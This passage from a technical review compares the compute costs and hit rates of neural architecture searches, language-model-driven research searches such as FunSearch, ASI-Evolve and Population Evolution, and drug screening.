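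ENAS searched for CIFAR-10 cells for 11.5 hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU. It made 310 passes over the training data, and its controller typically took 2,000 steps after each. If every step scored one candidate, ENAS scored about 620,000 candidates, at less than a tenth of a second each. Its final cells had an error of 3.54 percent, slightly worse than NASNet's 3.41 percent, but the search used about a thousandth of the GPU-hours or less.

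Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of separate candidates during the search. At each connection, their network applies every permitted operation $o$ to the input $x$ and adds up the results in adjustable proportions:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x).$$

Because the mixture varies smoothly with the numbers $\alpha$, the program can calculate how to change each one to lower the validation loss, as ordinary training does for the weights. It alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ on validation data and adjusting the weights on training data. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest proportions and trains the resulting network from scratch.

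One DARTS search took a day on a 1080 Ti GPU. Liu and colleagues ran four searches with different seeds, which took 4 GPU-days, and used one more to choose the best result. The number of trials is hard to state because the adjustments to $\alpha$ are training steps, which do not count as trials, and only four architectures were trained separately. The best one had an error of 2.76 percent, against 2.83 percent for NASNet's cell under the same training. A year later, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reported 2.82 percent from a search that took less than four hours on one V100.

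### What sharing did to the scores

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no candidate architecture can perform its best with weights it shares with all the others. Training one architecture changes the weights that suited the previous one.

*Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) measured how unstable the scores can be, using a space of 46,656 architectures. The researchers trained shared weights for 150 epochs and scored 10,000 of the architectures. They then trained the weights for another tenth of an epoch and scored the same 10,000 again. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.547, so about 23 percent of pairs had swapped order. If scores follow a bell curve and the noise in the two rounds is independent, roughly a quarter of the winner's apparent lead was luck. The true share is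 probably larger, because this estimate ignores any error common to both rounds, such as a lasting bias toward architectures that learn quickly.

Sciuto and colleagues tested for that kind of error in 2019 by also training candidates separately. They found that sharing changed the ranking so much that it no longer reflected how good the candidates were.

Short separate runs seem more reliable. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), which searched for networks that label every pixel of an image, trained 40 architectures for longer to see whether their ranking changed. The rank correlation between short and long runs was 0.90 for the 20 architectures chosen at random and 0.73 for the 20 that the controller had proposed. The controller's proposals were better on average and probably closer together in performance, which would make them harder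 to rank. The long runs lasted only 20 epochs, so the short runs could agree less with full training.

### Random search as a baseline

Because the scores were so noisy, the controllers might not have been helping much. Pham and colleagues checked by training one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77 percent, compared with 3.54 percent for the pair ENAS found. But ENAS chose its pair from many candidates, and the best of many random pairs is also much better than a typical one. A fair test gives random search the same compute and lets it keep its best result.

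Liu and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained 24 random architectures from their own search space, which took 4 GPU-days, the same as DARTS. The best had an error of 3.29 percent, compared with 2.76 percent for DARTS and 3.46 percent for a much larger human design. A sample of 24 has a 95 percent chance of including an architecture from the best 12 percent of the space, so an architecture from roughly the top eighth already beat the human design, although the random networks were trained with an extra trick.

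Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined random sampling with shared weights, without ENAS's controller. This did at least as well as ENAS on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a standard language benchmark. They found that none of the papers they surveyed could be repeated exactly, because none published its random seeds. Most reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search. Sciuto and colleagues compared several leading methods with random choice over many seeds and found them about equal on average.

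Other researchers have defended guided search. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, concludes that random search is less efficient than either guided or weight-sharing methods. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared one run of a weight-sharing method with 15 to 30 random models, which take about the same compute, in progressively harder search spaces. Results varied by problem, but the weight-sharing method was substantially better on some large, realistic tasks.

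These results are easier to reconcile given what people put into the search spaces. Zoph and colleagues found that random search was only slightly worse than their controller, and that the gap was smaller than in the first search. They took this as a sign that the new space was well built. They had filled it with operations that already worked in other networks and fixed the layout that joins the cells. These choices excluded most of the bad designs before the first trial, so the proposer had less to do.

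The training recipe mattered at least as much as the search. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, lowered the error of NASNet's cell from 3.41 percent to 2.65. That gain of 0.76 points is larger than DARTS's lead of 0.53 over random search. On Penn Treebank, the best of eight random cells in the DARTS study beat the best cell from Zoph and Le's search, which had tried up to 15,000. The eight used newer training methods, so the result is weak evidence about the search itself, but it shows that comparing searches by their published scores can be misleading.

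### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) removed most of this human help by searching for complete learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. Evolution filled these parts with basic mathematical operations such as adding, multiplying and taking the maximum, along with matrix multiplication. The search had no built-in neural networks or methods for training them.

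Almost all programs in such a space are useless, so each trial had to use very little compute. The researchers reduced CIFAR-10 to choosing between two classes and shrank each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. One processor core could score thousands of programs per second. The software first ran each new program on a few examples, and if the outputs matched those of an earlier program, it reused the old score. It also stopped a program early if its first results were poor. The largest experiments used about 10,000 processes and scored on the order of a trillion programs.

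Evolution rediscovered a good deal of machine learning this way. On artificial data, it found neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. On image data, it added other techniques that people already used, such as averaging the weights over training. In another experiment, the researchers started from a working algorithm and changed the task. When the algorithm had to avoid memorizing the data, evolution produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When training had to be fast, it produced a learning rate that declines over time.

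The best evolved program classified about 84 percent of the two-class images correctly, compared with 82 percent for a simple human-designed two-layer network. People had built far better image classifiers long before, so the result is impressive mainly because the search started from so little.

### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) also evolved programs, but it searched only for optimizers and started from AdamW, the standard one at the time. Good optimizers were rare in this space too. The researchers scored two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

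Each evolutionary search ran for three days on 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only 20,000 to 30,000 of them needed a score, because before any training the software rejected programs that could not run and recognized those that made the same calculation as an earlier one. Scoring a program meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the software stopped weak programs sooner. All the searches together took about 3,000 chip-days, which would be about ten searches and 250,000 scored programs.

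The researchers found that winning on such small tasks was a poor guarantee of doing well on large ones. They therefore retested the leading programs on tasks about ten times larger, and then on tasks a hundred times larger. They also deleted lines that made no difference, and ended up with a rule they named Lion. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ (the direction and rate at which the error rises as a parameter increases) and $m$ is a running average of past gradients, the rule is

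$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t.$$

Each parameter then moves by the same fixed amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in $u_t$, apart from a small extra pull toward zero. As *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains, Lion stores only $m$, while optimizers of the Adam family also store an average of squared gradients. For a model of 100 billion parameters at four bytes each, leaving out that average saves 400 gigabytes of memory.

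Lion improved the ImageNet accuracy of some image models by up to two points and performed about as well as AdamW or slightly better on language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, praises the search for producing a short rule that people can read and analyze, but warns that an optimizer found on small proxies needs careful testing at other model sizes.

### Trials and compute compared

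To estimate FLOP, the table scales chip time by each chip's peak speed relative to an H100 and counts $10^{18}$ FLOP per H100-hour. For AutoML-Zero, the estimate assumes 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second and $10^{10}$ FLOP per second on each core. The totals are rough, especially the one for AutoML-Zero.

| Search | Candidates scored | Compute per candidate | Total chip time | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
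| First architecture search | 12,800 | 42 K40-hours | 22,400 K40-days | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 2.4 P100-hours | 2,000 P100-days | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 3.8 K40-hours | 3,150 K40-days | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ENAS | About 620,000, on one batch each | Under 0.1 seconds on a 1080 Ti | 11.5 hours on a 1080 Ti | $10^{17}$ |
| DARTS | 4 finished architectures | 1 1080 Ti-day | 4 1080 Ti-days | $10^{18}$ |
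| Random sampling in the DARTS space | 24 | 4 1080 Ti-hours | 4 1080 Ti-days | $10^{18}$ |
| AutoML-Zero | About a trillion | Under a millisecond on one core | 30,000 to 140,000 core-hours | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ |
| Lion | About 250,000 | Up to 20 minutes on a TPU v2 | 3,000 TPU-days | $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

The number of trials needed rises steeply as people specify less of the answer. In the DARTS space, where people had already decided most of the design, 24 random trials produced a good network. AutoML-Zero evolved programs from scratch and needed about a trillion trials to produce a modest network. The Lion search also evolved programs, but it started from AdamW and looked for only one component, the optimizer, and it needed millions of times fewer trials than AutoML-Zero.

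Total compute does not follow the same pattern, because the researchers who specified the least also ran the smallest trials. If each of AutoML-Zero's trillion programs had needed the 2.4 P100-hours of a NASNet trial, the search would have occupied a million P100s for about 270 years. Small trials worked because sorting images of a few dozen numbers each into two classes is enough to distinguish programs that learn from programs that don't. It would be much harder to find such a small test for an idea that helps only in large models.

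People also have to decide how much freedom to give a search. *OPTScientist* (2026) says that open-ended searches over code tend to produce invalid or brittle programs that are hard to check, while narrow spaces produce only variations on known methods. ENAS and DARTS needed very little compute partly because they could find only architectures that their designers had allowed for.

### Which discoveries are still in use

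Current language models use few of these discoveries. Nearly all use the transformer, which people designed in 2017, or hybrids that combine it with other hand-designed parts. None of the well-known ones uses NASNet or AmoebaNet cells. Architecture search had more lasting success with small image models for phones, which have to be fast as well as accurate.

Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it in 2023 to train the language model MPT-7B. But the published recipes for large language models since then mostly use AdamW or, more recently, Muon, both of which people designed.

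The most widely used product of this period may be a much smaller one, a formula called Swish. A Google team picked it in 2017 after searching over short formulas for activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula by hand. Many open language models, including Meta's Llama family, now use it. A 2021 search that started from the transformer produced another formula, the squared ReLU, which the nanoGPT speedrun's record code uses. The leading laboratories keep most of their recipes secret, so they may be using other formulas.

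## Machine-learning searches run by language models

AutoML-Zero and the Lion search edited programs at random, and most of the results were useless. Since 2023, several groups have let a language model make the edits instead. The model has learned from a great deal of code and many research papers, so its changes usually run and often make some sense. A larger share of its edits succeed, but each one takes far more compute than a random edit.

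### A language model in place of mutation

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind. One of its problems was the cap set. Imagine a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each. The task is to choose as many points as possible so that no three lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. The researchers wrote a simple solver that adds one point at a time, and left the language model to write the short function that decides which point to try next. The search then repeated four steps:

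1. The software picked two earlier versions of the function, favoring those with high scores, and put them in order of score.
2. The language model read both and wrote a new version.
3. A scorer ran the solver with the new function and counted the points.
4. The software discarded programs that crashed or ran too long, and stored the rest with their scores.

The software stored programs in separate groups, or islands, so that an early success could not take over the whole search. From time to time it emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each from a good program found elsewhere.

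Unlike a random edit, a language model can compare two versions of a program and extend whatever made one better than the other. It does not have to be right often, because the scorer checks every program and a bad idea wastes only one trial. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496.

### From a million proposals to 17

In a FunSearch experiment, a fairly small model proposed about a million programs. The researchers estimated that repeating the experiment with an open model would use 15 A100 chips for two days and cost $800 to $1,400, or about a tenth of a cent per program.

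AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, needed only thousands of proposals. It used larger models, gave them a description of the problem and more detailed results, and let them edit hundreds of lines instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also sped up one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

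Later in 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented ShinkaEvolve, which needed about 150 proposals for one of AlphaEvolve's problems. The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Before scoring new programs, ShinkaEvolve rejects those too similar to earlier ones. It also uses several language models, choosing more often those whose edits have helped.

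Several other systems have since tried the same problem. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them with its own system. The table adds ShinkaEvolve.

| System | Language models | Proposals needed | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 | 460 | 2.6343 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several | About 150 | 2.6360 |
| SkyDiscover | GPT-5 | 89 | 2.6360 |
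| ASI-Evolve | GPT-5-mini | 17 | 2.6360 |

Part of the fall from a million attempts to 17 comes from better systems. When Xu and colleagues ran three systems on the same open model, OpenEvolve's results varied a lot between runs and leveled off well below the record, while ASI-Evolve reached it reliably. But 17 is the count from a fast run, and the problem had become better known. ShinkaEvolve's winning program places the circles in a spiral and then passes them to a standard numerical optimizer. A proposer that tries such an optimizer early needs few attempts, and ASI-Evolve starts with notes on what people already know about its task. The two counts also come from different problems, since FunSearch's was for cap sets.

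A search with so few proposals can spend more on each one to make it better. At a dollar each, 150 proposals would cost $150, less than a FunSearch experiment.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Circle packing takes seconds or minutes to score on an ordinary processor. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source tool that applies the same loop to training language models. An AI agent may edit only the file containing a small model's training code. After each edit, it trains the model for five minutes on one chip, keeps the edit if the validation loss improved, and otherwise undoes it. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent may not change the data or the scoring.

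Karpathy reported that he left an agent for about two days to tune nanochat, his project for training small chat models. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, one of which added a scaling factor he had overlooked in his attention code. He then tested the changes on a model twice as deep and said that they all carried over. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

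That is a hit rate of about 3 percent, compared with one success per 1,400 runs for Prime Intellect's agents on the nanoGPT speedrun. The standards for success were very different, since Prime Intellect required a statistical test, while autoresearch keeps an edit after a single good run, which may be luck. The speedrun agents also had to beat a more heavily tuned recipe. Karpathy's 11 percent is more reliable than his count of 20 because he measured it afterwards on a larger model.

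If the trials were as small as those in the public tool, all 700 took 58 GPU-hours. The agent's inference may have used more. At the earlier example's rate of 0.2 GPU-hours per proposal, 700 proposals would take another 140 GPU-hours.

### ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve

A group centered on Shanghai Jiao Tong University has run much larger trials. Its 2025 ASI-Arch paper reported 1,773 experiments, 20,000 GPU-hours and 106 new designs that beat the baseline. The same group's ASI-Evolve paper, by Xu and colleagues, reports 1,773 rounds and 105 such designs, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same search.

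The system searched for faster forms of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute that standard attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, and the researchers wanted designs whose compute grows more slowly. Their baseline was DeltaNet, a human design that achieves this. They gave the system about 150 notes from 100 papers. In each round, a language model read some of the best earlier designs and the relevant notes, then wrote a complete new design. A second agent checked the code for rule violations before any training, a third repaired crashes, and software rejected near-duplicates.

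Candidates then went through progressively larger tests. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the training takes roughly the following amounts of compute.

| Stage | Model size | Training text | Estimated GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 0.1 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | 2 |
| Large-scale check | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens | 780 |

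The actual figures were higher, averaging about 11 GPU-hours per round. New attention code is seldom written to use a chip efficiently, and small models leave much of the chip idle.

The 1,773 rounds produced 1,350 candidates, 105 of which beat DeltaNet at the verification stage. That is a success in 6 percent of rounds, or one per roughly 190 GPU-hours. By contrast, none of the Lion researchers' two million random programs succeeded. The two searches had different criteria for success, but the difference in hit rate is very large.

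Xu and colleagues also sorted the designs by origin. About 52 percent came from the notes, 38 percent came from the system's own earlier trials, and 10 percent were novel. Novel designs made up 6.6 percent of the 105 successes. They therefore succeeded about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for designs that built on earlier trials. With only seven novel successes, this gap could be due to chance, though one would expect unfamiliar ideas to fail more often.

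ASI-Evolve's search for reinforcement-learning algorithms (rules for training a model by rewarding good answers) had a lower hit rate. In 300 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters, it found ten algorithms that beat the standard one, GRPO. Only three of them, or 1 percent of rounds, still gave significant gains in every field on a model with 14 billion parameters. The largest gain was 12.5 points on a set of competition problems. Scores on that set move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 questions, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers.

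In a third search, a system wrote rules for cleaning training text and tested them without training a model. It applied each set of rules to 500 documents, and a language model graded 50 before-and-after pairs. The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text, which takes about 9,000 GPU-hours by the same rule. Nearly all the compute in a search like this goes into confirming the result. The model's average score across 18 benchmarks was 44.1, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text.

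### Population Evolution

In *Discovered, Not Designed* (October 2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested how much a search gains from such small trials. Their method, Population Evolution, searched for improvements to the training recipe of a language model with 185 million parameters. The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could change the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other training methods. The starting model, data, number of training steps and score (average accuracy on seven question sets) were fixed.

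The researchers ran five searches that trained every candidate on the full 97 billion tokens, a method they call direct evolution. Their budget allowed 14 proposals in each. Population Evolution instead ran five searches with 100 proposals each, and each search used its own slice of 2 or 5 percent of the text. A change that improved accuracy by 2 percent on its own slice was tested on the other four. If it gained at least 1 percent on two of them, it was tested on two slices of about 10 percent, and it had to gain 2 percent on both before the researchers trained it on the full text. Each search could read how its own and other searches' changes had performed on the slices, but not the full-scale results, because a few early successes might have pushed all five searches toward the same idea.

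| | Direct evolution | Population Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 70 | 500 |
| Full-scale runs | 70 | 39 |
| Candidates that gained at least 1% | 0 | 13 |
| Candidates that gained at least 0.5% | 6 | 21 |
| Best gain | 0.92% | 2.48% |

Meta's policy kept the researchers from reporting exact compute, but they did say that each complete set of five searches took thousands of GPU-hours. By the six-operations rule, a full-scale run takes about 108 GPU-hours, so direct evolution's 70 runs used roughly 7,600. Population Evolution's 500 small trials used an estimated 2,000 GPU-hours and its 39 full-scale runs another 4,200. If its total matched direct evolution's, the checks in between used about 1,400, and each of its 13 successes took close to 600 GPU-hours on average.

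The proposer may have been about equally good in both searches. Population Evolution's 13 successes are 2.6 percent of its 500 proposals. At that rate, 70 direct proposals would all fail about one time in six, so the result does not show that direct evolution produced worse ideas. Direct evolution's main handicap was that each idea took 108 GPU-hours to test.

The matched budget counts only training and scoring, not the compute used to make proposals, and Population Evolution made seven times as many. At 0.2 GPU-hours each, the extra 430 proposals add fewer than 100 GPU-hours, so including them would hardly change the comparison. The bigger weakness is that the researchers report only one complete run per method. The 13 successes also come from only three families of ideas: changes to the Muon optimizer, changes to how the model encodes token positions, and averaging the model's parameters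 over the last part of training.

Some of the gain may also come from a weak starting point. The researchers tuned the original recipe on each slice, where the best learning rates were between 0.00045 and 0.00054. They lacked the resources to tune the full-scale recipe and set its rate at 0.0002. The untuned rate affects both methods equally, but the 2.48 percent gain over the reference may be smaller over a well-tuned one.

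Meta's team repeated one of its searches, for predicting how long people watch a video, with several language models proposing the designs. Without sharing between searches, 4 of 10 designs by GPT-5.5 passed the larger-scale test, compared with 57 of 60 by Claude Opus 5. The best larger-scale gains were 1.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 2.6 percent for Claude Opus 5. The team also tried other search programs, and with one of them, Karpathy's autoresearch, all 20 of GPT-5.5's designs passed. So the search procedure can affect the hit rate as much as the model does.

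### Ten thousand dashcam experiments

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) published the records of a single search with 10,469 completed experiments. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days working on a program that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. Li ran them with an open-source tool called Orze, and Li's email address carries the tool's name, so the test was not independent.

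The data consisted of 1,500 videos, half of them showing a collision or near miss. A large pretrained vision model, the backbone, had already turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a trial trained only a small network on top of it. The score was average precision, which reaches 1 if the program ranks every collision above every other video. The search space had six backbones, five networks for combining frames over time (encoders), four ways to summarize the result, three loss functions, four batch sizes, three learning-rate schedules, five clip lengths and five training lengths:

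$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 5 = 108{,}000.$$

Each of these combinations also had six to eight continuous settings to choose, such as the learning rate. The agents tried 2.4 percent of the combinations.

In each cycle, an agent read the leaderboard, a summary of recent trials and the latest failures, then proposed three to five configurations. Another program made variants of the promising ones by slightly changing their settings. This produced 42,042 candidates over 1,683 cycles. The software dropped near-copies, ranked the rest by priority, and completed a quarter of them.

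Sixteen H100 chips provided 10,368 GPU-hours over 27 days, or about one per experiment. The chips spent only 3,227 of those hours on training, or 0.3 per experiment. Calls to the two language models cost about $2,000, or 19 cents per experiment. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the chips would have cost about $21,000, about ten times as much as the calls.

#### Separating the bug fixes

Late in the search, people found four bugs. The scoring code loaded the wrong split of the videos, so it tested candidates on contaminated data. The training code ignored the agents' choices of loss function and of how to summarize frames. The scoring code also treated short clips differently from the training code. As people fixed these bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.885, then 0.896, then 0.925.

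An analysis of the whole record would credit these jumps to the search. Li therefore based the main analysis on the 3,003 experiments that finished after the last repair. The model for progress was

$$AP^*(N) = a - bN^{-c},$$

where $AP^*(N)$ is the best score after $N$ experiments, and a larger $c$ means that the search gets close to its limit $a$ sooner. The estimate of $c$ was 0.34 for the whole record and 0.11 for the part after the repairs, so most of the apparent progress had come from debugging.

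The agents could repair crashes, and 52 of their 64 attempts worked the first time. They did not notice the silent bugs, in which the code did not do what the configuration specified. Li says the bugs affected about 8,975 experiments. Only 7,466 finished before the last repair, so the larger figure is either wrong or includes repeat runs.

#### What the language models added

Li compared the agents with three baselines. Two drew from the 3,003 configurations the agents had already proposed, one in random order and one with a standard statistical search method. The third drew 172 new configurations at random from the whole space and trained each.

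| Method | Best score after 50 runs | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they ran | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random order, agents' configurations | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Statistical search, agents' configurations | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Fresh random configurations | 0.965 | 0.975 | |

The first two baselines beat the agents because shuffling moves some of the agents' later, better proposals to the front. Fresh random configurations are a fairer comparison, and the agents led them by 0.020 after 50 runs and by 0.010 after 100. Even this comparison favors the agents, because their "first 50" runs came after more than 7,000 earlier experiments, while the random search started with none.

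These scores are also higher than the 0.925 that Li reports as the best result of the entire search, and Li does not explain the discrepancy. The validation set held only 177 videos, and the ranking of configurations on it had a correlation of 0.71 with their ranking on the test set, so differences of a few thousandths mean very little here.

Most of the agents' lead probably comes from choosing the backbone V-JEPA 2, which all of the 100 best experiments used. It was trained on video, while the other backbones were trained on still images. Once a configuration used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 percent of the remaining variation. The agents worked with image backbones for the first ten days before one of them proposed it. If V-JEPA 2 had been on the list of backbones from the start, a random search over six backbones would have had a 95 percent chance of trying it within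 17 runs. If the agents thought of it themselves, adding it to the list was their most valuable contribution, and a random search could not have made it. Li describes the winning combination as one that no human proposed, which suggests that the agents thought of V-JEPA 2 themselves but does not settle the question.

### Hit rates and compute side by side

The inference column uses an assumed 0.2 GPU-hours per proposal, except for FunSearch and the dashcam search, whose researchers reported costs. The actual figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

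| Search | Hit rate | Compute per trial | Inference | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | One record from runs of about a million programs | Minutes or less on a processor | $800 to $1,400 per experiment | The solver, apart from one function, and the score |
| ShinkaEvolve, circles | One record in about 150 | Minutes or less on a processor | 30 GPU-hours | The problem and its score |
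| Autoresearch | 3% | 0.1 GPU-hours in the public tool | 140 GPU-hours | Model code, data, time limit, score |
| ASI-Evolve, attention | 6% | 11 GPU-hours on average | 350 GPU-hours | Codebase, baseline, rules for valid designs, 100 papers |
| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning | 1% after the larger test | 150 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter model | 60 GPU-hours | The standard algorithm, the benchmarks, 10 papers |
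| Population Evolution, language model | 2.6% of proposals | 2 to 5 GPU-hours on a slice, 108 in full | 100 GPU-hours | Starting model, data, training steps, score, pass marks |
| Dashcam search | Not comparable, because of the bugs | 0.3 GPU-hours | $2,000 | Data, score, most of the list of options |

AlphaEvolve is left out because Google has said only that thousands of proposals suffice. Users must supply a starting program and an automatic scorer, and tests can take hours on AI chips.

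In the searches on language models, 1 to 6 percent of trials succeeded. At those rates, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes between 50 and 300 trials, far fewer than AutoML-Zero's trillion programs. But every success was a modest gain over a baseline that people chose, and requiring a larger gain would lower the rates. In Meta's search, raising the required gain from 0.5 to 2 percent cut successes from 21 to 3.

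### Checks on larger models and other data

All the AI searches in the table were checked by something beyond the score that guided them, and the gains were smaller under those checks. Xu and colleagues trained five of their 105 attention designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0 across 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2, a newer human design. The weakest averaged 51.1, about level with DeltaNet. On the six benchmarks not used in the search, the best design led DeltaNet by 0.7 points. Each design has only a single score, so some of the differences may be noise. Speed was the reason to want such designs, and the language-model judge penalized slow ones, but nobody had yet turned the winners into fast code.

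Peng and colleagues found that some gains disappeared on new problems. Their searches produced a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raised a coding score by 6.6 percent in the larger test. On 632 other coding problems, it solved 23.10 percent, compared with 23.26 percent for the unmodified algorithm. The researchers had chosen it by its score on the earlier problems, and luck probably accounted for much of that score. But every video-recommendation design that Population Evolution produced beat the reference on average on data sets the search had never used.

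The opposite error occurred with the best language-model recipe, which scored 1.2 percent worse than its direct parent on the slice where the search found it, but 0.3 percent better at full scale. A search that required every step to improve on its parent would have discarded it.

Li also tested 31 random configurations on a second collision task, which used videos from FedEx vehicles, and a different backbone performed best. Because the configurations were random, the result is evidence about the search space but doesn't show whether the agents would have done well on the new task.

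### How varied the proposals are

The formulas for the best of $n$ draws assume that the draws are independent. A language model that keeps returning to the same few ideas makes fewer independent draws than trials. If idea quality follows a bell curve and 100 proposals are variations on ten ideas, the best idea is about 1.5 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5, though tuning each idea would recover some of the difference.

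Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) found that agents with more varied ideas tended to perform better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and that deliberately increasing the variety also improved performance. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems that propose research projects. The idea stages of systems that automate the whole research process gave the most feasible proposals, but one of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also gave the least original ones. Feasible proposals are more likely to run, but a search limited to safe proposals will rarely find a large improvement.

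Using many agents does not automatically help. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment in which writers with access to AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. It also cites evidence that groups of AI agents can settle on one idea too early. Li's two agents, which read the same leaderboard, also became more alike in what they explored. On a scale where 0 means that both explored the same configurations and 0.69 means no overlap, the difference between them fell from 0.48 when the second agent joined to about 0.13 at the end. Li's prompts required at least one idea per cycle that avoided the winning backbone and one that avoided the winning encoder, but the searches still spent long stretches near the current leader.

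### Research questions without a score

The searches described so far each had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no such number, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper's central question was about the personas of language models, and the other's was how to detect when data in tables has changed in kind. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, chips for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

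They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, used hundreds of GPU-hours and wrote up the results.

The failures came from poor decisions about what to test and what to conclude. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas. They rejected the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after quick tests on small or hand-made data sets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, often for faults that the human experts also found later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same approach.

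More trials would not have solved this. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unused, even though they could see what remained and had instructions to use it. Their trials were too weak to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. If a quick test misses a good idea half the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure loses half of the good ideas it tries, and a bigger budget helps only if the agent uses it to re-test. On the nanoGPT speedrun, agents could use the validation loss to see which failures were close enough to re-test, but these questions had no such signal.

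Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still limited to two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They also say nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is on open questions like these and how much is on improving a known score, where agents have already beaten skilled people.

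## Search costs in automated science and mathematics

Chemists and mathematicians also run automated searches, but their trials are physical tests and attempted proofs rather than training runs. Some of these trials require a robot and a furnace, while others require only language model inference.

### Compounds tested per drug lead

Drug companies often start with high-throughput screening, in which robots add hundreds of thousands of stored compounds, one at a time, to small samples of a protein or cell and measure the effect. Compounds with a measurable effect are called hits, and the much rarer hits that chemists consider worth developing into a drug are called leads. Payne and colleagues at GlaxoSmithKline reported in 2007 that about 70 screens for new antibiotics, each covering 260,000 to 530,000 compounds, had produced five leads. That is roughly four to seven million tests per lead.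 They put the success rate at four to five times lower than in other areas of medicine, which suggests around a million tests per lead elsewhere.

Ranking compounds with a model before testing them can greatly raise the hit rate. In 2002, Doman and colleagues compared this approach with screening unranked compounds, using a protein linked to diabetes. Screening 400,000 compounds gave 85 hits, or one per 4,700 tests. They also used a docking program, which calculates how well each molecule fits the protein's shape, to rank about 235,000 other compounds. They tested 365 of the best-ranked and got 127 hits, or about one in three. The hit rate was about 1,600 times higher, although the two libraries differed and many of the hits were weak. A higher hit rate also does not guarantee an equally large gain in leads.

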